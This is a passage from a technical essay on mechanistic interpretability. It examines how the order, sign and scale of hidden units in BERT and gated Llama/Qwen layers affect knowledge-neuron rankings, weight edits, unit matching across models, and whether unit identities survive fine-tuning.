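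Ranking units by raw activation has some justification in a freshly trained Llama model, where activations may be roughly comparable between units. This is because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages an extreme imbalance between $u_i$ and $v_i$ during training. But weight decay does not determine the signs, since it penalises a weight and its negative equally, and a later step such as preparing the model for quantisation can change the scales.

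### Comparing one unit across prompts

Raw activation is more reliable for ranking prompts by how strongly they activate a single unit. Rescaling the unit by a positive factor multiplies all its activations by the same amount, so the prompts stay in the same order. Flipping the unit's sign reverses the order.

Dai and colleagues made such comparisons in BERT. The two Dublin units' activation averaged 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 on one about enjoying a "Dublin experience". Across all facts, the published averages for the selected units were close to those of 2021. For units chosen by raw activation, the averages hardly differed between the three kinds of sentence: 2.472 for sentences with both head and tail, 2.312 for those with only the head, and 2.244 for random sentences.

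BERT's units have fixed signs and scales, so these averages are meaningful. In the same experiment on Llama, where signs and scales aren't fixed, an average over several units would give more weight to those with larger scales. Flipping the sign of one of two units could also turn an average of 6 into nearly zero. Researchers would have to compare each unit with itself, or average the units' contributions instead.

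### Ties

Even if a score is invariant, the list of top units can depend on their order in the file when units tie. Suppose three units score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and we want the top two. Many programs break the tie by taking whichever unit comes first in the file, so swapping the two tied units changes which one is on the list.

Exact ties are common in ReLU layers because every inactive unit contributes zero, but those units rarely rank near the top. Ties in counts are more likely to cause problems. To erase a relation, Dai and colleagues took the 20 units that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts. These frequencies are whole numbers, so several units could easily tie for 20th place. Keeping every unit above a threshold avoids the problem, because tied units are either all kept or all dropped. Reordering the units can also alter the rounding, but this can change the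 ranking of two units only if their scores differ by a tiny amount.

### Splitting a unit changes an invariant ranking

Clones are a more serious problem because they can change the ranking without changing the output, even when the score is invariant under reordering, sign flips and rescaling. If we split unit 2 of the toy layer evenly, each clone contributes only 0.75, so unit 1, which contributes 1, replaces unit 2 as the top-ranked unit.

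The split also lowers the relative cutoff, which is 0.2 times the highest score. Before the split, the highest score was 1.5 and the cutoff was 0.3, so unit 3, which scored exactly 0.3, did not exceed it. After the split, the highest score is 1 and the cutoff is 0.2, so unit 3 exceeds it. The list grows from two units to four.

An uneven split can put a clone almost anywhere in the ranking. With the earlier split into contributions of 4.5 and −3, one clone ranks first by a wide margin and the other ranks last, as if it counted against the answer.

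For some scores, we can undo the damage by adding up the clones' scores. Gradient times activation has this property because the gradient depends linearly on the value vector:

$$h_i\,v' \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} + h_i\,v'' \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} = h_i\,v_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

When a unit is split into clones, the clones' scores also add up to the original score under integrated gradients that move the whole layer together, but not under zero-ablation. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.9 as long as at least half of a unit's contribution remains, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing the unit lowers the probability by 0.8, so it scores 0.8. After an even split into two clones, removing either one leaves half the contribution and doesn't change the probability, so both clones score zero.

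Any ranking of hidden units by importance depends on how finely the layer's computation is divided among them, and fixing their order, sign and scale does not remove this dependence. How much this limits such rankings in practice depends on how much redundancy trained models contain.

### Edits

An edit to a unit's weights can also depend on signs and scales. Dai and colleagues' rule for replacing one fact with another changes a unit's contribution by $h_i(8\,e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$. If we make the same edit in a gated layer after rescaling the unit, the change is

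$$c\,h_i\,(8\,e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

The strength of the edit is thus proportional to $c$. In the toy layer, editing unit 3 adds 8 copies of the new answer's embedding before the fourfold scaling and 32 after it. Editing unit 2, which has an activation of −1.5, subtracts 12 copies of the new answer's embedding and adds 1.5 copies of the old one's, which pushes the model away from the intended answer. After a sign flip, the same edit pushes the model toward that answer. In both cases, the edit produces different outputs in two models that were previously equivalent.

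We have to divide such an edit by $c$, just like the value vector, to carry it over correctly. Sweeney derives the corresponding rule for the residual stream and calculates the error from ignoring signs. A weight change with the wrong sign is off by twice its size, so its squared error is four times its square. If half the signs are wrong, the expected squared error is twice the squared size of the whole update.

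He tested this with adapters, small sets of weight changes learned in fine-tuning, on the task of judging whether a film review is positive. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.5% without its adapter and 94.5% with it. After he relabelled the model's residual stream, transferring the adapter with the right order but no signs gave 52.3%, while including the signs gave 94.4%. In TinyLlama, the transfer without signs kept about a quarter of the adapter's benefit. These tests concern the stream's coordinates, not hidden units, but the arithmetic of a missing sign is the same for both.

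Zeroing an activation has the same effect in every version of the layer, and so does doubling it, since $2(c\,h_i)(v_i/c) = 2h_i v_i$. Dai and colleagues' main tests of their units use these two operations, so they would carry over to a gated model unchanged. The effect of setting an activation to a chosen number, such as 5, depends on the version, because the unit then adds $5v_i/c$.

The two ways of erasing a relation also differ in whether the result depends on the units' scale. Replacing the value vectors with zeros removes the units' contributions at any scale. Replacing them with a placeholder's embedding, as in the 2021 version, would add that embedding multiplied by $c\,h_i$ in a gated layer, so the result would depend on $c$, an arbitrary choice in how the model's weights are written.

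## How can order, sign and scale be fixed so that a unit's name carries over?

A researcher who wants "unit 2141" to mean something outside one model file can record exactly which file the number refers to, rewrite every model in a standard form before numbering its units, or match one model's units to another's.

### Naming the file or describing the unit

The easiest remedy is to identify the exact model file when publishing a unit's number. The model's name is not enough, because Dai and colleagues used the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters and the open-source replication used the one that ignores them, so "BERT-base, layer 9, unit 2141" could refer to either of two unrelated units. A revision identifier specifies one upload of a model. A digest such as SHA-256, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets readers check that their copy is identical. Sweeney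 released both for the normalisation weights he inspected in five models.

A matching digest confirms that two files are the same, but a different digest doesn't show whether the units are still in the same order. Shuffling the units changes the digest, but so does converting the model to a lower-precision number format, which leaves every unit in its place.

A unit can instead be identified by its weights. Each unit in BERT-base has 768 input weights, one constant and 768 output weights, and we can use these 1,537 numbers to find it in any reordered copy. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches the hidden units of small classifiers in a similar way, by joining each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list. For a classifier of Yelp reviews, each list has 773 numbers.

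In a gated layer, the linear weights $u_i$ and the value vector $v_i$ depend on the unit's sign and scale, but the gate weights $g_i$ don't. A reader can therefore find the unit by its gate weights and compare its value vector with the published one. If the original has $v_i$ and the copy has $v_i/c$, the ratio of the original to the copy gives $c$, including its sign.

This fails if someone has also relabelled the residual stream, because that moves the entries of all three vectors, but it doesn't change the angles between a unit's own vectors. Gerstner and Schütze sort gated units into six classes by the cosine between $u_i$ and $v_i$ and the absolute cosine between $g_i$ and $v_i$. Reordering, sign flips, rescaling and relabelling the stream don't change either number. Two numbers are too few to identify one of the 11,008 units in a Llama-7B layer, but they can reveal a wrong match.

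### Rewriting the model in a standard form

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) defines a canonicalization as a rule that sends all equivalent versions of an object to a single one of them. For a gated layer, such a rule must fix scale, sign and order.

**Scale.** We can give every value vector a length of 1:

$$u_i \to \lVert v_i \rVert\, u_i, \qquad v_i \to \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

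The activation becomes $\lVert v_i \rVert\, h_i$. This works for every unit except an idle one, whose value vector is zero.

Other conventions are just as legitimate. For ReLU networks, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) instead scales the incoming weights to length 1. A third option is to minimize the sum of the squared weights, which gives $u_i$ and $v_i$ equal lengths in a gated layer. The choice affects any ranking by activation. Suppose the three-unit layer from before, with activations of 2, −1.5 and 1, has linear weights of lengths 4, 1 and 1 and value vectors of lengths 1, 1 and 4.

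| Convention | Activations | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors of length 1 | 2, −1.5, 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Linear weights of length 1 | 0.5, −1.5, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Equal lengths | 1, −1.5, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

So a convention makes a ranking by activation reproducible, but the ranking still depends on which convention is used. The units' contributions to the answer's logit are 1, 1.5 and 0.3 under every convention, so ranking by contribution would give the order 2, 1, 3 in all three rows.

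Training with weight decay does not reliably fix the scale, even though weight decay pushes towards the smallest sum of squared weights. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) proved in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that for ReLU networks exactly one choice of scales reaches this minimum. They then trained very small networks of 392 weights with weight decay, and none of them reached it. Anyone who wants a standard scale therefore has to impose it after training.

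**Sign.** Making the first entry of every value vector positive doesn't reliably fix the signs in Llama or Qwen, because flipping the first coordinate of the residual stream reverses all those entries. Making the largest entry positive doesn't either, because a flip can reverse that entry too.

A rule that uses a token's output vector is safe from this. Let $e_w$ be the row of the output matrix that gives word $w$ its score, and choose each unit's sign so that $v_i \cdot e_w$ is positive. Relabelling the stream changes both vectors in the same way, so their product stays the same, just as a unit's activation does. If $v_i = (3, -1)$ and somebody flips the first coordinate, the first-entry rule reverses the unit, but the token rule leaves it as it was. (If we multiply $e_w$ by the weights of the final normalisation step first, the rule also survives the rotations that some compression methods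 apply.)

This rule is unreliable for a unit that hardly affects word $w$. If the product is 0.001, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the unit's sign. We could instead use the sign of $g_i \cdot u_i$, which needs no choice of word, but Gerstner and Schütze found that many units have gate and linear weights that are nearly at right angles, so this product would often be close to zero. A better rule is probably to find the word that each unit affects most strongly and make that effect positive. This rule is unstable only when a unit promotes one word about as strongly as it suppresses another.

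**Order.** *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts the units in a layer by their constants $b_i$ and reorders their weights to match. This would work in BERT, but Llama's feed-forward layers have no such constants. Their units can be sorted instead by the length of each unit's gate weight vector, which none of the symmetries in question changes.

Exact ties occur in stored weights. In one normalisation layer of Llama-3.2-1B, Sweeney found that 345 of the 2,048 weights had the same value. But no two coordinates had matching weights in all 33 of the model's normalisation layers, so sorting coordinates by their weights in more layers can break such ties.

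### Near-ties

Near-ties are harder to deal with. Suppose the constants of BERT's 3,072 units were spread evenly over a range of width 1. Neighbours would be about 0.0003 apart, and adding 0.001 to one of them would move that unit about three places. If one unit moves from 100th place to 2,000th, the 1,900 units it passes also get new numbers, even though they haven't changed.

Shalizi's notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* suggests looking for a canonical version of each model, such that models with similar weights always have similar canonical versions. Dym and colleagues prove that no rule for ordering hidden units can guarantee this. A sorted list of single numbers hardly changes when 0.300 and 0.301 change places. But each hidden unit has a vector of weights, and when two units change places in the order, their vectors can be very different, so the canonical version can change abruptly.

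Their theorem on rotations and reflections also covers sign rules. A unit's weights $(u_i, v_i)$ can be changed gradually into $(-u_i, -v_i)$ without passing through zero. The two ends are equivalent, so they must have the same canonical version. A rule that never jumps would have to keep the original sign all the way or reverse it all the way, and either choice gives opposite versions at the two ends. Every sign rule therefore flips abruptly somewhere.

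A standard form is reliable for two exact rewritings of the same model, apart from rounding, but much less reliable for two models with slightly different weights.

### Orderings in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians met the same problem when they began to estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of one best setting. Reordering $n$ hidden units gives $n!$ equally good copies of every setting, and a sampling program can spend time needlessly moving between them. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) describes a "forced identifiability prior" that allows only settings in which the chosen parameters are in increasing order. With three hidden units, this keeps one of the six orderings. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) also recommends constraints on the weights, because they help the sampler explore. Laurent and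 colleagues define an "identifiable model" whose units are sorted and have weight vectors of length 1.

*Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) instead holds selected weights at constant values, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. These weights have to be fixed before training, because changing a weight to a chosen constant in a trained model would usually change the outputs.

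These conventions serve their purpose even when units nearly tie, because the order of two similar units doesn't affect the network's predictions, though it does affect any published unit number.

A standard form also doesn't settle how many units there should be. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need. Minimising the squared weights fixes the scales, but not the order of the units or how the network divides a unit into clones. For example, if two clones have $\sqrt{0.3}$ and $\sqrt{0.7}$ times the original's input and output weights, they contribute 30% and 70% of its output, and their squared weights add up to the same total as the original's.

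### Matching units to a reference model

Matching units between models avoids the need for a universal numbering. We choose one model as the reference, run it and a second model on the same text, and record every hidden unit's activation at every token. We then compute the correlation between each unit of the reference and each unit of the second model. Rescaling a unit doesn't change these correlations.

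Taking the best partner for each unit separately can assign the same partner twice. Matching programs therefore solve an assignment problem, which means choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of the reference and unit $j$ of the other model, Sweeney's version is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \lvert C_{i,\pi(i)} \rvert, \qquad s_i = \text{sign}\,(C_{i,\pi^*(i)}).$$

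The program pairs units by the size of their correlation, then takes the signs from the matched pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. This took a few seconds for 4,096 coordinates, but the computation can grow with the cube of the number of coordinates. From 8,192 coordinates upwards, Sweeney used a shortcut that considers only the 200 strongest candidates for each coordinate and picks pairs greedily. In a test with 4,096 coordinates, the shortcut got 94.7% of the pairs right, while the full method got them all right. This trade-off matters for a layer as large as Llama-7B's.

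The absolute value is necessary when signs can flip. In the table, the true pairs are A–2, B–3 and C–1, and the two units in each of the last two pairs have opposite signs.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Unit B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| Unit C | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With absolute correlations, the true pairing has a total of 2.75, and no other pairing has a total above 1.2. With signed correlations, the true pairing's total falls to −0.95, and the highest total is 1.2, from pairing A with 2, B with 1 and C with 3. This pairing gives only A its true partner, because the true partners of B and C have the lowest correlations in their rows.

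Sweeney proves that if the coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and at least two have flipped sign, matching on signed correlations ends up getting a share of the pairs right that exactly equals the share of coordinates that haven't flipped, however much text it uses. With random signs, this share is about one half. The result requires at least two flipped coordinates because a single one could avoid its partner only by displacing another.

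He tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat, after applying a known random relabelling to each model. Signed matching recovered between 49.4% and 49.9% of the pairs, and absolute matching recovered 100%. These figures are for coordinates of the residual stream, but the argument also applies to hidden units in gated layers, whose signs can also flip. Signs can't flip in BERT's plain layers, so signed correlations are the right choice there, and a correlation of −0.9 doesn't indicate the same unit with its sign reversed.

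Exact copies need very little text. In TinyLlama, two sentences with 22 tokens between them were enough to match all 2,048 coordinates. Sweeney also gives a condition for the result to be stable. If the best pairing beats the runner-up by $m$, and every correlation is off by at most $\epsilon$, the best of $d$ units' pairings stays the same as long as

$$2d\epsilon < m.$$

In the example, $m$ is 1.55 and $d$ is 3, so errors of up to 0.25 are harmless. For thousands of units the condition is very strict, but matching often succeeds without meeting it.

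The main danger is that the algorithm always returns a complete pairing, whether or not the units correspond. If one model has two clones of a unit, one clone is paired with the proper partner and the other with whichever unit is left over. A unit that is inactive throughout the text has no correlations to match on. How well matching works between models with different training is a separate, empirical question.

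### Git Re-Basin

The best-known earlier method is *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which reorders the units of one model to match those of another, so that averaging the two sets of weights gives a working model. It can find the order in three ways. The first compares activations, as above. The second compares weights and needs no text. The third learns the order by training the averaged model to make fewer errors. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the third performs best but takes an extra round of training.

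In an ordinary multi-layer network, comparing weights is harder than comparing activations, because reordering one layer also rearranges the input weights of the next. As *PLeaS* (2024) explains, Git Re-Basin therefore uses a greedy solution. In a transformer, the residual stream lies between the feed-forward layers, so if two models share the stream's coordinates, we can match each layer's units separately.

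*Git Re-Basin* searches only over reorderings, which is enough for BERT's hidden units. In a gated layer, its weight comparison can miss a match between a unit and its sign-flipped copy, as signed correlations can, because the flip reverses the unit's linear weights and value vector.

Every match to a reference also depends on which model is the reference. *Latent States in Neural Networks* instead averages the signatures of all the models, matches each model to the average, and repeats. This favors no single model, but adding another model can change the average and therefore the numbering.

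### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

All of these methods look inside the model. Sweeney's Proposition 6.1 shows that they have to. Suppose that a procedure compares two models, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and returns the relabelling $A(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ that carries names from one to the other. If it uses only the models' outputs, its answer can't change when somebody applies a symmetry $H$ to the second model:

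$$A(\theta_1, \theta_2 H) = A(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

But to be correct, its answer has to follow the units to their new places:

$$A(\theta_1, \theta_2 H) = H^{-1} A(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Both can hold only if $H$ changes nothing. For example, suppose the procedure pairs unit 1 of the first model with unit 2 of the second, and we then swap units 1 and 2 of the second model. The swap leaves the outputs unchanged, so the procedure still pairs unit 1 with unit 2, although the correct match is now unit 1.

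Sorting the units by their weights puts two equivalent models into the same standard form, but this doesn't contradict the proposition. The swap changes the positions of the weights, so sorting then applies a different reordering. It therefore meets the second condition but not the first. For a tanh network without redundant units, Sussmann's theorem even implies that the outputs determine the sorted version, so we could speak of "the first unit in sorted order" as a property of the function. However, the outputs don't determine where that unit is in a particular file.

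### An audit for unit names

The check that Sweeney applied to BERT, where two knowledge neurons turned up under new numbers, can serve as a general recipe:

1. Run the ranking method on the original model. Save the list of units, their scores and the model's outputs on a few prompts.
2. Draw a random symmetry of the right kind and record it. For BERT, this is a reordering of each layer's hidden units. For Llama or Qwen, it should also include random signs and scales, say between 1/4 and 4.
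3. Apply it to all the weights involved and check that the outputs agree up to rounding. Apply a forbidden change as well, such as a sign flip in BERT, to confirm that the check can fail.
4. Run the ranking method again from the beginning. The raw unit numbers should differ from the saved ones.
5. Translate the new numbers back with the recorded reordering. The units, their order and their scores should match the originals.
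6. Repeat with several random draws. Sweeney used up to 20.

The forbidden change in step 3 should fail by a wide margin. When Sweeney gave TinyLlama extra constants that write to the residual stream and left them out of the relabelling, its logits changed by up to 10.1, against less than 0.0001 for a correct relabelling. For steps 4 and 5, he ranked residual coordinates in four models by gradient times activation. The top-ten lists had no coordinate numbers in common until they were translated, after which all ten agreed.

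If step 3 fails, the likely cause is a programming error or a change that isn't a symmetry. If step 3 succeeds and step 5 fails, the score probably depends on signs or scales, as raw activation does in a gated layer. An audit of Llama that only reorders the units would miss this dependence.

The same recipe can test a naming convention. If the method names units by their place in a standard form, those names should stay the same in step 4. To test a matching program, we withhold the recorded symmetry and see whether the program recovers it. Neither test reveals near-ties, because an exact symmetry leaves the sorting quantities unchanged apart from rounding. To find near-ties, we can add a little random noise to the weights and count how many names change.

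## Do the named units stay the same after fine-tuning or retraining?

Training changes a model's outputs, so no reordering, sign flip or rescaling of hidden units can turn a model into its fine-tuned copy or into a separately trained model. Whether "unit 2141" means the same thing in two models depends on their training history, and researchers have to measure it. The evidence so far suggests that a unit number usually keeps its meaning in a fine-tuned copy but has no shared meaning with the same number in a model trained from scratch.

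### Why training keeps the numbering

Each training step makes small changes to a unit's weights without moving them to another position, so a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's numbering.

The numbers themselves have no influence on training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, point out that it makes no difference whether we reorder the hidden units before or after training. Let $w$ be the weights, $P$ a reordering of the units and $L$ the training loss. Reordering the units reorders the gradient in the same way, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

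$$Pw - \eta\,\nabla L(Pw) = P\big(w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)\big).$$

The same is true of Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, because it updates every weight by the same rule. It would not be true of an algorithm that trained unit 7 faster than unit 2141.

In a model trained from scratch, a unit's position in the layer depends only on the random starting weights. If a unit for capital cities is at position 2141 after one run, a run with new random weights may not produce a similar unit. If it does, that unit is equally likely to be at any position.

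Two units could still gradually exchange functions, so Sweeney presents the persistence of positions as an empirical finding, not a theorem.

### Fine-tuned copies

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on feed-forward units. To detect whether one model descends from another, they tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For each pair, they matched hidden units by the similarity of their linear weights $u_i$, then measured how closely the matched positions followed the original order. In all 69 related pairs, the positions agreed so closely that unrelated models would have a negligible probability of agreeing that closely. These pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. In unrelated pairs, such as Llama 2 and the original Llama, the agreement was no better than chance.

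The test shows that descendants keep much of the numbering, but it doesn't show that every unit stays in place. If only a fifth of the units matched their own positions and the rest matched at random, the rank correlation would be about 0.2. In a layer of 11,008 units, that correlation would give a p-value of around $10^{-100}$.

Sweeney studied residual coordinates rather than feed-forward hidden units. He compared activations between related models and counted how many coordinates best matched the coordinate at the same position in the other model. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% did, and between several base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which descends from the mathematics version, also matched that version at every position. The DeepSeek model matched the older Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining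 run, at only 0.2% of positions.

The remaining 3.8% of coordinates may not have moved. For the same two Qwen2.5 models, matches based on 27,044 and 36,010 tokens of text disagreed on 6.4% of coordinates, so the matching is uncertain by more than 3.8%. Keeping the inherited numbering also worked as well as fitting a new one in a practical test. An adapter for judging film reviews, moved from the mathematics model to the base model, scored 84.4% with the inherited numbering and between 84.2% and 84.5% with fitted reorderings, whether or not they allowed sign flips.

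Pruning is an exception, because it removes units and renumbers the rest. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which reduced each feed-forward layer from 14,336 units to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues matched the first layers of the two models and found that the surviving units came from all over the original layer. If the survivors kept their order, a unit at position 7,000 would now be near position 4,000. The smaller model also has 28 layers instead of 32, so both the layer number and the unit number in a label such as "layer 20, unit 7000" can be wrong.

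### The same position with a different role

A unit can keep its position and number while its weights change enough to give it a different function. In Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B with its mathematics version, nearly all residual coordinates matched best with the coordinate at the same position. The median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.300, however, so a coordinate can behave quite differently from its best match.

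*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) compared the feed-forward units of Llama 3.1 8B with those of its Instruct version. For each of the 458,752 units in each model, it multiplied the unit's linear weights by the output matrix and recorded the top-ranked token. That token was the same in both models for 75.4% of units and changed for about 113,000.

Unit 1,442 in layer 26 was one of the units that kept their top token, in its case "dog". Davies held its activation at a high value in the Instruct model, which then always chose dogs when asked about its favourite animal. This is good evidence that this unit kept its role through instruction tuning.

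The 75.4% is a rough guide to how many others did. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a tiny shift in the weights can put "dogs" ahead of "dog", which would count as a change even though the unit's role is the same. On the other hand, the comparison ignores the gate and the value vector, so a unit could keep its top token and still activate on different text or promote different words.

Units that help recall facts may be especially likely to change when fine-tuning teaches new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) provides evidence that such fine-tuning mainly alters the associations in feed-forward layers, while attention patterns change very little.

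### Following units through training

If a unit changes gradually, it may be easier to recognise from one saved version of the model to the next than from the first to the last. Sweeney tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B nine times, with three random seeds each for encyclopedia text, code and mathematics. He saved the model every two steps, matched the units in each version with those in the next, and combined the matches into one map from the first version to the last. For comparison, he also matched the first and last versions directly.

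| What was matched in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct after 200 steps | Correct after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units, step by step | 96.3% | 72.6% |
| Feed-forward units, endpoints only | 75.7% | 30.7% |
| Residual coordinates, step by step | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Residual coordinates, endpoints only | 38.3% | 27.9% |

The matching method identifies 30.7% of feed-forward units correctly. The other 69.3% are errors of the method, as are all the other losses in the table, because units don't change position during training. A match counts as correct if it leads back to the position where the unit started, so keeping the initial numbering gets every unit right. Sweeney reports this perfect score only for residual coordinates, but the same reasoning applies to feed-forward units.

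Small errors add up over a long chain, because when one step confuses two units, later steps carry the mistake forward. If every step lost the same share of units, 96.3% after 100 matches would become about 75% after 750, which is close to the average that Sweeney found. But individual runs varied too much for a steady loss to explain everything. Step-by-step matching recovered 97.5% of feed-forward units in one of the code runs and 13.3% in one of the mathematics runs, where matching only the endpoints recovered 42.5%.

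A few bad matches in a chain can make the final map almost entirely wrong. Sweeney traced one such failure in the residual coordinates of Llama-3.2-1B, where two of the 750 matches misplaced nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates. The final map was 0.29% correct, even though 728 of the matches were perfect.

Many of the errors probably also come from too little text, since each match used about 500 tokens. When Sweeney repeated the endpoint match of residual coordinates with more text for one pair of fine-tuned models, accuracy rose from 41.1% with 270 tokens to 99.4% with 7,873. He doesn't report the same test for feed-forward units.

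The errors matter when someone uses the map. Sweeney took a direction that made one fine-tuned model's text more positive and transferred it to another model through the combined maps. After 200 steps, the transferred direction in feed-forward layer 14 had 84.8% of the effect of a direction extracted from the second model itself, but after 1,500 steps it had only 38.3%. Step-by-step matching is therefore useful mainly when the original numbering has been lost and the intermediate versions still exist.

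### Units that recur in separately trained models

We can't use a unit's position to find its counterpart in a separately trained model, and it may not have one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for feed-forward units that recur across five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every unit in the first model with those of every unit in each of the others.

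With so many candidates, some pairs will correlate fairly well by chance. The team therefore subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they could find after randomly mixing the units within each layer of the other model. For unit $i$, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual unit and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

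Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. Matched units tended to lie at similar depths. Universal units were usually inactive, with occasional strong activations, as one would expect of units that respond to one specific thing.

The examples of universal units include units for individual letters, for a comma just before the current token, for medical text and for years between 1700 and 2050. These are general features of text, not single facts such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. If knowledge neurons were no more likely to recur than other units, a list of four would contain between 0.05 and 0.17 universal units on average. They could well be more likely to recur, since knowledge neurons and universal units are both selected for standing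 out, but these experiments don't test that.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal units through the training of five GPT-2 Small models. The universal share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. The share depends more on the threshold than on the amount of training. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. More than 80% of universal units were still universal in the next saved version, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

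Zeroing the universal units changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing the non-universal units had little effect. The paper says the second group contained all the non-universal units, which would be about 94% of the total. It would be very surprising if removing that many units barely affected GPT-2, so this comparison needs an independent check. The results also come only from small models with plain layers.

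So far, there is less evidence of matching units in larger gated models. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, in a different order and from different random weights. They matched the two models' feed-forward units once by the gate and once by the linear branch. If many units had true counterparts, the two methods should have produced the same pairs, but after 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens they agreed no better than chance. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.027, which is weak evidence because it is the lowest of four. The test may have missed some counterparts because it didn't allow for opposite signs in the linear branch.

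Sweeney compared residual coordinates between models from separate pretraining runs and kept only the pairs whose match and sign stayed the same across three different kinds of text.

| Models compared | Residual coordinates with a stable partner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 1.0% |
| Two versions of TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 of 2,048 | 0.5% |

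Even these pairs corresponded only weakly. Sweeney pushed both coordinates of each pair by eight standard deviations and compared the effects on the models' outputs. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the smaller Qwen models, the average correlation between the effects was 0.185 when he accounted for the sign and about zero when he ignored it.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, suggests why so few residual coordinates match. The residual streams of nine separately trained Pythia-70m models differed by what looked like random rotations, which spread each coordinate of one model over all the coordinates of another. This doesn't rule out universal feed-forward units, because rotating the stream doesn't affect hidden activations. Using learned features instead doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that sparse autoencoders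 trained from different seeds learn mostly different features.

### Does a fact keep its top-ranked units?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the knowledge neurons for a fact keep their rank after fine-tuning, or whether their counterparts rank highly in a model trained from another seed. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) comes closest, measuring how much the weight changes from fine-tuning overlap with "degenerate" knowledge neurons, groups of units that can replace each other in expressing a fact. A large overlap would show that fine-tuning changes these units, but not whether they still rank first afterwards.

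A unit's rank also depends on the rest of the model, so the evidence on positions can't settle whether the same units will be named after fine-tuning. In the three-unit layer used earlier, the units contribute 1, 1.5 and 0.3 to the correct answer. If fine-tuning makes unit 1's value vector 60% longer and leaves the other two units unchanged, unit 1 contributes 1.6 and overtakes unit 2, even though unit 2 has the same number, weights and activation as before. Changes in later layers could also alter the ranking, because they change the gradients in Dai and colleagues' score.

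The fine-tuning test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the same scoring method on a model and its fine-tuned copy and compare the lists position by position for facts that the copy still gets right. They would also need to run the method twice on the original model with different paraphrases, to measure how much the lists vary without any fine-tuning.

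## What can be reported that does not depend on how units are numbered or scaled?

A claim about "unit 2141" is useful only to readers who have the same file or a reliable way to match their copy to it. Researchers can instead report quantities that anyone can compute from any equivalent copy of the model. Some of these describe the output of a single unit, while others don't involve units at all. The less a quantity is tied to a single unit, the harder it is to turn a finding into an edit of a few specific weights.

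### The vector a unit writes

The closest substitute for a unit's number is the vector $h_i v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream. Signs and scales cancel in this product, and it doesn't depend on the unit's position in the file. For the three-unit layer used earlier, a researcher could report that one unit adds a vector that raises the correct answer's logit by 1.5. A reader with a shuffled and rescaled copy can compute this vector for every unit on the same prompt and look for the one that matches.

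The vector a unit writes contains more information than a score. Suppose two units both raise the logit of "Dublin" by 1.5, but the first also raises the logit of "Cork" by 1.5. Only the second helps the model choose "Dublin" over "Cork", and this difference is visible in the vectors they write but not in their scores for "Dublin".

A unit's written vector changes length from prompt to prompt. In a gated layer, there is also a description that doesn't depend on the prompt:

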